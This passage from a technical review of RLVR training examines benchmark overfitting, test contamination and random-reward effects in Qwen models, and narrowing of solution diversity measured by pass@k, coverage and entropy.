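On MATH, the oracle copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 74.00 percent and the standard copy 74.04, so the OPG is −0.04 / 74.00, or −0.05 percent. The untrained model scored 68.80, so both copies improved by about five points. Training the oracle copy on the test problems brought no extra benefit.

The OPG is similar to a train–test gap, but both copies answer the same problems, so the difference can't come from one set being harder than the other.

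The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for comparison. DeepScaler is a large collection of mathematics problems, and HeadQA consists of questions from Spanish medical exams. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Untrained | RL on training set | RL on test set | OPG, RL | SFT on training set | SFT on test set | OPG, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
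| MATH | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05 | 42.00 | 64.20 | 34.58 |
| GSM8K | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16 | 75.36 | 79.04 | 4.66 |
| DeepScaler | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66 | 23.51 | 36.76 | 36.04 |
| HeadQA | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53 | 35.52 | 52.24 | 32.01 |

The contrast between the two methods is striking, but supervised fine-tuning is a poor yardstick here because it mostly damaged the model. On MATH, the copy fine-tuned on the test problems did worse on those problems than the untrained model did. (On HeadQA its score equals the untrained model's to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error.)

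Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks no longer discriminate, because the training and test problems are so alike that a model gains nothing from seeing the test problems in advance. Another possible explanation is that the model had memorized very little by the time they stopped training. They trained for five epochs with five responses per problem, or about 25 attempts at each. In the 20-epoch run, the model at epoch 5 was still doing worse on its training problems than on held-out ones, and Tan and colleagues found no significant harm from showing problems up to 25 times. So the OPG might be near zero on almost any benchmark after five epochs.

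A longer oracle run would help decide between these readings. The single-problem experiments show that, with enough repetition, RLVR can raise accuracy on a problem to nearly 100 percent. If an oracle trained for 100 epochs reached 95 percent on the MATH test problems while the standard copy stayed at 74, the OPG would be 22 percent, and the same benchmark would appear to discriminate well. The paper's robustness checks varied factors other than training length, including the model family, the kind of question and the KL penalty, and the OPG stayed between 0.16 and 1.58 percent in those three checks.

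The paper's experiments with smaller training sets also suggest that the test sets can be used to distinguish between models. When the 3-billion-parameter model trained on only a tenth of the GSM8K training problems, it scored 82.95 percent against the oracle's 87.98, an OPG of 5.7 percent. The corresponding OPG on HeadQA was 6.8 percent. Both are larger than the SFT gap on GSM8K. But on MATH, training on a tenth of the problems worked about as well as training on all of them, so the criticism of redundancy applies more to MATH than to GSM8K or HeadQA.

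### Splitting the results by difficulty

Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that averaging over easy and hard problems hides a gap. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort MATH problems into five levels of difficulty, trained one copy of the model on each level, and tested every copy on the training problems of all five levels. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the five copies had similar averages, from 78.6 to 80.1 percent. But on the hardest level, the copy trained on those problems scored 64.0 percent, 9.1 points above the other four copies' average of 54.9. The copies trained on levels 1 to 4 led the others on their own levels by only 2.6, 1.4, 3.6 and 5.6 points.

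Some of that lead may be memorization, since each copy was answering problems it had trained on. A separate test set, with equal numbers of problems at each level, offers a rough check. Training on level 5 raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 52.0 to 64.0 percent on the level 5 training problems, but only from 50.0 to 52.5 percent on the level 5 test problems. That looks like ordinary overfitting, concentrated on the hardest problems. The 3-billion-parameter model showed the reverse, gaining 3 points on the training problems and 25 on the test problems. Neither result is strong evidence, because the test scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 problems per level, and the researchers picked these checkpoints by their scores on that same test set.

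Nor does the experiment show that the near-zero OPG was concealing anything. The standard copy in the OPG comparison had trained on problems of every level, whereas each of these copies had trained on one. A direct check would compute the OPG of the original pair level by level. Averaging can certainly dilute a gap: nine points on a tenth of the problems add only 0.9 points to the total. But if the total is zero, the oracle can lead on hard problems only by falling behind on easier ones. (The paper's tests with semantically distant and counterfactual problems concern the shift gap instead.)

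### Rewards from a coin toss

Contamination is harder to dismiss, and it gained attention in RLVR research through experiments with rewards that carried no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, replacing the verifier with progressively worse ones. The model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
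|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among 64 earlier samples | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The same rewards mostly failed to improve other model families. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo models stayed about the same or got worse. In tests on Qwen alone, almost any new reward would have looked like a success.

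Shao and colleagues suggested that training brought out a behavior the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code, which it can't run. Its answers included code 65 percent of the time before training and over 90 percent afterward, even with spurious rewards. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for answers without it.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the gain comes from writing code more often. With code in 65 percent of answers, the expected score is 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4, which matches the starting score. If the model wrote code every time and its accuracy with code stayed the same, it would score 60.9. Switching to code would then account for at most 11.5 of the 21.4 points gained. The rest must come from higher accuracy on answers with code, answers without it, or both, whether through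 recall, better formatting or something else.

Part of the reported gain may come from a baseline that was set too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu objected that a model said to reason better after training should at least beat the untrained model with ordinary prompting. *Spurious Rewards*, a review of the paper by the chip company Graphcore, reports that critics put the untrained model at 64.3 percent, about 15 points above the published baseline. Measured from there, random rewards gained 6.5 points and true rewards 14.2, so random rewards still helped but no longer came close to matching true ones.

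### Could the model have seen the test?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the gains on Qwen and looked for their cause in the pretraining data. They gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and asked for a continuation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.60 percent of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.80 percent. On LiveMathBench, whose problems came out after the Qwen model, the rate was 0.0 percent for both models.

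This *partial-prompt probe* is strong evidence that the problems were in Qwen's pretraining data. Some endings are easy to guess, so LiveMathBench serves as a control. When shown 80 percent of each problem's text, both models completed about 5 percent of the LiveMathBench problems exactly.

It is less certain whether the model had also memorized the answers. Qwen answered 53.6 percent of the truncated MATH-500 problems correctly, but in the example that Wu and colleagues print, it first writes out the missing half of the question and then solves it. A model that remembers a question and is good at mathematics could therefore answer correctly without remembering the answer. The probe can also miss contamination, for instance if the pretraining data contained only a translation or paraphrase of the problems.

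To see whether random rewards work without contamination, Wu and colleagues built *RandomCalculation*, a generator of arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. It combines whole numbers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, by the four basic operations. They trained on 700 five-step or ten-step problems and kept 300 for validation. Exact answers run to many decimals, so they replaced the usual reward of 0 or 1 with partial credit:

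reward = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the right one, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the right answer is 8,586 and the model gives 8,686, which is about one percent off, the first penalty takes its maximum of 0.5 and the second is about 0.006, so the reward is 0.49, nearly half the full reward.

With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and surpassed the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and produced marginal gains at most, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues concluded that the gains on MATH-500 came from contamination rather than mathematical ability.

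The comparison changes too many things at once to establish that. RandomCalculation problems are new, but they also require long exact arithmetic, a different skill from solving competition problems, and they use a different reward function. Perhaps the model had no underused habit, like writing code, that would have helped. A closer control would be new competition problems as difficult as those in MATH-500. Problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are close to this. Shao and colleagues report that random rewards raised the score on the 2024 problems by 10.2 points. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than all their models, the weak and spurious rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. In the partial-prompt probe, Qwen completed 20 percent of the 2024 problems and none from 2025. These results fit contamination well, but each year has only 30 problems,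 so a 10-point gain is about three problems.

### How can a random reward teach anything?

A random reward gives every response an expected advantage of zero, so contamination alone doesn't explain why training with random rewards would lead a model to produce memorized answers. The February 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, and Wu and colleagues work through the same idea in a two-token example.

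Clipping typically sets a range from 20 percent below a token's old probability to 20 percent above it. Within this range, updates from random rewards cancel out on average. Outside it, clipping blocks updates that would move the probability further away and allows those that bring it back. For a token with an old probability of 0.5, the range is 0.4 to 0.6, and the corrections at the two limits roughly balance. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has an effect, and it pushes the probability up. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already confident about, which could include memorized solutions if the model is contaminated.

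Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject this account, deriving bounds on the clipping effect and arguing that it is too weak to act as a learning signal. In their analysis, clipping lowers entropy, which makes the model more decisive but does not by itself guarantee better answers. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which they attribute to the models' strength. They reason that a strong model produces few wrong responses, so random rewards reinforce few of them and do little damage. This better explains why random rewards might be harmless than why they would help. The paper also cites Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent improvement from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to heuristics in the algorithm and artifacts of evaluation.

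In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026), Yan, Li and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. As Qwen was trained with incorrect rewards, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell, but the perplexity of the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. Yan and colleagues then copied internal activations from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, to see which layers restored the correct answers. They traced the effect to layers 18 to 20, where they think the model retrieves a memorized answer, and to later layers that adapt to it. They could strengthen or weaken the effect by scaling certain neurons there.

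This is the most detailed evidence for recall, but its definition of leakage is partly circular. Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. On a contaminated benchmark, this also includes any question the model now solves because it formats its answer properly or reasons better. Their control shows that this can happen, because accuracy on LiveMathBench also rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute these gains to formatting and latent ability.

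### Gains without leaked problems

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains from random rewards that leaked test problems can't explain, because the arithmetic word problems used for testing were newly generated. Random rewards did little for OLMo-2 checkpoints saved during the main part of pretraining. But they raised the accuracy of the first checkpoint from *mid-training*, a later phase with more curated and task-focused text, by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5 percent.

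The eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four finished between 59.0 and 77.5 percent, so the other four must have averaged between 8 and 17 percent, close to where they began. Someone who ran only one seed could have reported either a major success or a failure. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and it was above 10 points at only three.

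Two experiments by Mao and colleagues help narrow down the cause. In the first, they trained an earlier and a later checkpoint on identical responses with identical random rewards. When the responses came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was the same for both, so the account by Chen, Li and colleagues can't explain the difference without some further property of the model being trained. In the second, they replaced every question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23 percent. The training prompts contained no questions whose answers the model could have recalled, so training must have made it better at using abilities it already had.

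In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) still call the question open because the experiments differ in prompts, clipping and models. There is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math had seen much of MATH-500. But no one knows how many of the 21.4 points came from each of recall, formatting and a better choice of method, and the shares probably differ between models. Mid-training may also have taught OLMo-2 the style of grade-school word problems without showing it any of the test items, a milder form of familiarity that isn't quite contamination.

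B can rise by 20 points even when the reward is unrelated to correctness, which matters more for measuring overfitting than the exact split does. On this benchmark, true rewards gained only 7.7 points more than random ones. This weakens some of the evidence about saturation. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single problem, it gained 26.0 points on MATH-500, hardly more than the 24.1 from rewarding wrong answers. Rahman and colleagues reported that Qwen models tolerate 70 percent wrong labels, but this is likewise weak evidence that those models had learned something general from the correct ones.

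### Detecting problems used in RLVR

Test problems can also leak into the RLVR stage itself. Partial prompts are poorly suited to finding this, because RLVR rewards the model's responses and never trains it to reproduce the question. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* uses the similarity between responses instead. Its measure, *Min-kNN distance*, works as follows:

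1. Sample m responses to the problem. The paper uses 32.
2. For each pair, count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one response into the other, and divide by the length of the longer one. Turning "340+68=408" into "340+68=398" takes two substitutions in ten characters, a distance of 0.2.
3. For each response, keep only the distance to its nearest neighbor.
4. Average the k smallest of these. The paper uses k = 10.

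A low score suggests that the model trained on the problem. Here is an invented example with four responses and k = 2:

| Pair of responses | Distance, trained problem | Distance, new problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

For the trained problem, the nearest-neighbor distances of the four responses are 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.20, and the two smallest average 0.10. For the new problem, they are 0.50, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.55, and the two smallest average 0.45. Averaging the distances over all pairs of responses would separate the problems much less well, giving 0.47 for the trained problem and 0.58 for the new one. This is because RLVR tends to leave a few clusters of similar solutions, and responses in different clusters can still be far apart. In the example,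 responses 1 and 2 form one cluster and responses 3 and 4 form another.

The paper reports accuracy as AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen training problem as more suspicious than a randomly chosen new one. Guessing gives 0.50. Over eight models, the detector averaged 0.70, ranging from 0.57 to 0.80, while the best rival method averaged 0.60. Paraphrasing the problems lowered the detector's AUC only slightly, from 0.72 to 0.71. In a model trained on both mathematics and code, the detector scored 0.80 on mathematics and 0.69 on code.

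An AUC of 0.70 means that when the detector compares a training problem with an unseen one, it ranks them wrongly three times in ten. That error rate is too high to establish that a model trained on a particular problem, though it may be low enough to raise suspicion about a whole benchmark. Setting a threshold is also difficult, because responses to unseen problems become more alike during RLVR too, only more slowly. For the four publicly released models, the unseen problems came from different sources than the training problems, and harder problems might produce longer and more varied responses whether or not the model had trained on them. For the other four models, the unseen problems were of the same synthetic kind as the training problems. The AUC for those models averaged 0.68, compared with 0.72 for the public ones, so the difference in sources probably doesn't fully explain the detector's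 results. The detector also works less well on problems that the model already knew from pretraining, which are the ones most likely to cause trouble.

### Building a better held-out set

The most reliable way to avoid contamination is to test on problems written after both the pretraining and the RLVR data were collected. Such problems can't have leaked into either dataset unless they were recycled from older ones. A benchmark works this way only for models trained on earlier data. The AIME 2025 problems were new to Qwen2.5, but they aren't new to models trained on later text. A partial-prompt probe takes little compute, and running it on a newer benchmark as well shows how many problem endings a model can guess without having seen them.

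Measuring the train–test gap requires test problems from the same source as the training set, but near-duplicates of training problems in the test set will shrink the gap and can hide overfitting. An experimenter can search for these before training and remove them. A second test set from another source shows whether the gains carry over. Combining the two sets would make it hard to separate the train–test gap from the effect of changing the source.

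Generating test problems provides an unlimited supply of new ones. RandomCalculation's problems are entirely new but test one narrow skill. Changing the numbers in existing problems keeps more of the original variety, and a model that does much better on the originals than on equally hard variants has probably memorized something. Someone has to check that the variants are still solvable and no harder than the originals.

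Researchers should fix difficulty levels before training and include enough problems at each level that one lucky answer doesn't move the score by 2.5 points. Running the oracle comparison within each level would show whether the test set can detect memorization, provided the oracle trains long enough to memorize. Gupta and Joshi also recommend testing more than one model family and including runs with random and format-only rewards. If a random-reward run raises the held-out score nearly as much as a run with the real reward, the score is weak evidence of what the model learned from the verifier.

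## Does training narrow the range of solutions a model can find?

The measurements so far have mostly scored one response at a time, so they can't show whether training has removed some of the ways a model could solve a problem or left it unable to solve some problems at all. Researchers often call both losses *diversity collapse*, but a model can lose one of its methods for a problem and still solve that problem every time.

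### Measuring coverage and variety

Pass@k detects lost problems. If each sample solves a problem with probability p, at least one of k samples solves it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p, and replacing it with the observed success rate gives an estimate that is too low on average. The usual remedy is to draw n samples, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

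where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. With ten samples, two of them correct, there are 120 groups of three, and 56 of these contain only wrong answers. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the first formula gives 0.49.

When k equals the number of samples n, the pass@k estimate for each problem is 1 if any sample was right and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues computed pass@256 from 256 samples, so a single lucky response could move a problem from unsolved to solved.

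Entropy measures variety rather than success. *Token entropy* describes the policy's choice at one position:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum is over every possible next token v, and researchers usually average H over many positions. *Answer entropy* is the same formula applied to final answers. If a model answers 17 × 24 with 408 in 80 percent of samples and 398 in the rest, its answer entropy is 0.50 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms).

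Answer entropy is the same whether the model reaches 408 by one method or by several, and it rises when the model makes a greater variety of mistakes. Token entropy can rise with differences in wording that have nothing to do with method. To avoid both problems, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, used tasks with several valid solutions, such as coloring a graph, and verifiers that identify which solution the model found. Their *pairwise correct-mode diversity* (PCMD) is the probability that two correct responses use different solutions:

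PCMD = 1 − Σ q_c²

Here q_c is the share of correct responses that use solution c. A policy that splits its correct responses equally between two solutions scores 0.5, and one that always uses the same solution scores 0, regardless of their accuracy.

### Base models catch up with more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models typically overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem.

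They also followed a GRPO run on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH, with 821 others held out. All figures are percentages.

| Step | Training pass@1 | Held-out pass@1 | Training pass@256 | Held-out pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 10.2 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 64.3 | 63.9 |

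The train–test gap in pass@1 grew from about zero to 14 points, which is overfitting in the classical sense. But pass@256 also fell on the training problems, so some problems became harder for the model to solve even though it was trained on them. Poor generalization therefore doesn't fully explain the lost coverage.

How much pass@256 falls depends heavily on how long training lasts. By step 150, held-out pass@256 had dropped by less than a point, and in a comparison of six algorithms, three finished with a pass@256 slightly above the base model's. On MATH-500, the GRPO run raised pass@256 from 96.2 to 97.2 percent by step 150, but the score fell to 95.4 percent later in training.

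Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions the base model could already produce. In one comparison on AIME 2024, the trained model solved 19 problems, all of them among the 23 that the base model solved. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's responses, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve. Raising the RLVR-trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped slightly but didn't restore coverage, so less random sampling doesn't fully explain the loss.

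### How common solutions crowd out rare ones

The verifier gives every correct solution the same reward, so the reward itself doesn't favor having only one. The narrowing comes from how often the policy samples each solution. In a simple model of training, each possible solution i has an adjustable score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The expected policy-gradient update to a score is then proportional to

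p_i · (r_i − J)

where p_i is the solution's probability, r_i is its reward and J is the policy's average reward. Suppose a policy uses one correct method 40 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, and otherwise fails. J is then 0.5, so the common method's score rises by 0.20 units and the rare method's by 0.05. Both gain on the wrong answers, but the common method also pulls further ahead of the rare one, and at the next step the difference is larger still.

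Chance narrows the range further, because a group of rollouts can miss a rare method entirely. A method with probability 0.1 is absent from 43 percent of groups of eight rollouts, and one with probability 0.01 is absent from 92 percent. In an idealized analysis, d'Aliberti and colleagues show that a method's expected contribution to the update approaches zero as the method becomes rare, which makes it hard for training to recover the method.

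Training Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on five kinds of task lowered PCMD in 14 of the 15 combinations. In the Python task, the model initially solved 73 of 128 held-out problems in more than one way. After training, the lowest count among the three algorithms was 22. Storing one example of each correct solution the model had found, and training on the stored examples equally often however rarely the model produced them, improved both accuracy and variety. This supports the explanation that common solutions crowd out rare ones, although the extra practice on correct examples may explain some of the gain in accuracy.

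Solutions from some leading commercial models also vary very little. GPT-5.6 Sol colored 128 graphs correctly in all 1,024 attempts, but two attempts at the same graph gave the same coloring 95.1 percent of the time. Without a version of the model from before RLVR for comparison, it is unclear which stage of training caused this.

The usual KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the base model, but it does little to protect alternative solutions. If the base model uses two methods equally and the policy drops one, the penalty is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, for the whole response. The divergence would be infinite if computed in the opposite direction. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, call the choice of divergence a neglected key to preventing diversity collapse. In one experiment by Yue and colleagues, a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same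 but made pass@128 much lower.

### One success in eight

Losing a method doesn't by itself lower pass@k, which depends only on p, the total probability of all correct responses to a problem. For pass@256 to fall, p has to drop close to zero on some problems. This presumably happens because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so an approach that training reinforces on one problem also becomes more common on others, where it may fail.

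Chen and colleagues explain why training does so little to make up for such losses. The value of a small increase in p for pass@k is the derivative

d/dp [1 − (1 − p)^k] = k(1 − p)^(k−1)

With k = 256, the derivative of pass@k with respect to p is 256 at p = 0 and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ at p = 1/8. If the model solves a problem in one rollout out of eight and p really is 1/8, pass@256 is already 1 − (7/8)^256, about 10⁻¹⁵ below 1. Further training can make success on that problem more reliable, but it can barely improve pass@256.

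One success in eight rollouts doesn't prove that p is 1/8. When p = 0.01, at least one of eight rollouts succeeds about 8 percent of the time, and pass@256 is 0.92. Chen and colleagues allow for this by averaging the derivative over the plausible values of p, starting from a uniform prior. The result is 8.73 for a problem with no successes, 0.27 for one success and less than 0.01 for two or more. The contrast is far smaller than the first calculation suggests, but most of the potential gain is still in problems with no observed success. The model can already solve many of those problems if it has more attempts. When p = 0.05, all eight rollouts fail two-thirds of the time, but at least one of 256 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

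As a test, they trained separate models using only problems with 0, 1, 4 or 8 successes. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's level on two benchmarks. Training on the other groups could lower pass@256, and the losses were larger at higher success rates.

However, the groups differ in the direction of their updates as well as in difficulty. When all eight rollouts fail, every update pushes probability away from a wrong response, and when all eight succeed, every update pushes it toward a right one. (Ordinary GRPO would skip both cases, so the experiment needed a different update rule.) Discouraging wrong answers frees probability for alternatives, which could raise pass@256 regardless of the problems' difficulty. Training on problems the model solves half the time, but using only the failed rollouts, could separate the two explanations.

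The last fifteen epochs of the 20-epoch run lowered pass@256 on OlympiadBench and Minerva and barely raised pass@1. Chen and colleagues tried several ways to prevent this, all using the variant that gives correct answers 0.3 times their usual weight. Their own method, Bayesian boundary gating, weights each problem by the averaged derivative (with k = 16) and skips problems whose averaged derivative is very small.

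| Training | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@256 | Minerva pass@1 | Minerva pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| 20 epochs | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |
| Stopped after 5 epochs | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
| Skipping problems solved 6 or more times in 8 | 37.9 | 77.2 | 35.0 | 80.8 |
| Bayesian boundary gating | 37.1 | 78.5 | 37.1 | 81.1 |

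Gating kept most of the gain in pass@1 without losing coverage. Stopping after 5 epochs recovered at least half of the lost coverage but gave up 2 to 3 points of pass@1. Each row comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Lucky guesses and rare successes

A high pass@k may reflect guessing. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer with probability 0.64. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes *CoT-Pass@K*, which uses the same estimator but counts a response as correct only if both its answer and its written reasoning are right.

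They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR. By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as usual. By the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and another competition set, and the trained model did no better on Minerva.

An 8-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning, checking each response several times, and Wen and colleagues confirmed some of its verdicts by hand. The judge might still favor trained models because they tend to show more of their working. Yue and colleagues had checked a small number of responses by hand. Among GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5 percent of the time, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On similarly hard AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6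 and 4 of 6. They also found the crossover in programming, where passing a whole set of tests by luck is difficult. Guessing probably inflates the base model's score on hard problems with numerical answers, but it doesn't explain the crossover everywhere.

Even a genuine solution may be too rare to be useful. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, measure *Cover@τ*, the fraction of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of this quantity:

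pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ, for τ from 0 to 1

The weight is the same function as the derivative above. At k = 256, 95 percent of the weight is on τ below 0.012, so pass@256 mostly measures how many problems a model can solve about once or more per hundred attempts.

When Dragoi and colleagues gave the base model 8,192 attempts per problem on a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers, it solved every problem at least once (a pass@k of 1). RLVR with GRPO greatly increased the share of problems the model solved dependably. Averaged over five mathematics tasks with out-of-distribution test problems, the share it solved in at least 20 percent of attempts rose from 14.9 to 22.7 percent, and the share it solved in at least 80 percent of attempts rose from 1.1 to 12.0 percent.

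RLVR may also enable a model to solve some problems that the base model couldn't. Across OlympiadBench, Minerva and AIME 2025, Chen and colleagues identified 265 problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. After two epochs of training, the model solved 70 of these at least once. After twenty epochs, it solved 38 of them, but it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

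Some of these changes are sampling noise. If p stayed the same and the two evaluations together produced c successes, the probability that all of them fell in the later one would be C(256, c) / C(512, c), which is 0.5 for one success and 0.03 for five. Only 3 of the 38 gains had five or more successes, while 32 of the 152 losses were on problems the base model had solved at least five times. Noise alone doesn't explain the net loss, because it would produce about as many gains as losses.

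The evidence for new abilities is much weaker. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average will fail all 256 attempts 28 percent of the time, so a problem that seems newly solvable after training may be one the base model could already solve occasionally. No finite number of failures can show that the base model's chance of success was zero, so it is hard to determine with pass@k whether RLVR creates new abilities.

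### Where in a response the alternatives disappear

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, traced the loss to the first step of the solution. They used Countdown, the number puzzle from the weight experiments, because a program can list every valid solution to it. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, and measured coverage, the share of valid solutions that appeared in 320 samples. The base model's coverage was 9.7 percent because it rarely wrote answers in a valid format. Coverage reached 33.7 percent at step 50, then fell to 11.1 percent by step 275, while pass@1 rose from 5.1 to 28.5 percent between those two steps. In a separate GRPO run, pass@1 rose from 12.1 to 42.9 percent while coverage fell from 46.7 to 26.8 percent.

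Between training steps 25 and 275, valid solutions written by the solver became less probable under the model, especially in the tokens before the first arithmetic operation. Log-probability fell by an average of 4.50 nats per token before that operation and 0.28 after it.

Zhou and Li then supplied the first step by starting the model's response with a phrase such as "Let me try: 4 *". At step 275, the model produced a valid solution with that first step 21.2 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent when it chose its own first step. Some increase is automatic, because the phrase rules out every other first step. But at step 50 the model succeeded only 11.3 percent of the time from the same phrases, so its ability to finish these solutions had improved. The model had also used 28 first steps at step 50 that it never used in 320 samples at step 275. When they supplied these, the model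 at step 275 succeeded 52.9 percent of the time, about as often as at step 50.

Some of the lost variety appears to be recoverable. Asking the model for a different method had little effect, but blending some of its later layers with their weights from step 50 raised coverage from 11.1 to 15.2 percent without lowering pass@1. However, Countdown solutions are only a few steps long, and Zhou and Li found that mistakes after the first step matter more as solutions get longer.

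Responses that open with the same words can still take different first steps toward a solution. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a GRPO-trained version of Qwen3-4B that typically began its answers to AIME problems with "Alright, I have this problem". Sixteen responses to a problem had an average of 3.2 distinct openings, compared with 15.6 for the base model. They also built a hybrid that samples from the base model but uses the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differ, which happens at about 4 percent of positions. The hybrid kept 90.5 percent of the trained model's gain in pass@1 and solved 67.5 percent of problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model.

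In the main test, all 1,920 of the hybrid's responses began with "Alright". A model can therefore try different solutions even when its responses start with the same word, and counting distinct openings can exaggerate how much the range of solutions has narrowed. Kim and No, in *Where Rollouts Begin*, likewise report that a policy's choice of first token is sharply concentrated but unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

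Narrowing also depends on the training that came before RLVR. Zhou and Li compared two families of 7-billion-parameter models on six mathematics benchmarks. Applying RLVR directly to Qwen2.5 raised pass@1 from 37.9 to 51.0 percent but left pass@64 at about 76, and the entropy of the first calculation fell from 1.06 to 0.74 nats. In the OLMo-3 series, RLVR followed supervised fine-tuning and preference training. There it raised pass@1 from 50.8 to 61.3 percent and pass@64 from 78.4 to 82.8, while entropy fell only from 1.27 to 1.14. The two families differ in data and training methods, so the comparison doesn't identify why OLMo-3 kept more variety, but it shows that RLVR can improve accuracy without much narrowing.

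### When too little variety stops learning

GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers, so a loss of variety can also bring training to a halt. For a problem with success probability p and a group of g rollouts, the expected variance of the rewards within the group is

p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

With eight rollouts, the expected variance of rewards within a group is 0.219 when the success probability p is 0.5, but only 0.017 when p is 0.02. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) derive a threshold of p = 0.083, below which most groups of eight have identical rewards and so provide no learning signal. By symmetry, the same is true above 0.917, where most groups are entirely correct.

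Entropy doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects p. A policy with very low entropy gives nearly the same response every time, so it tends to solve a problem either almost always or almost never. If it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, the variance is zero for every problem, even though pass@1 is 0.5.

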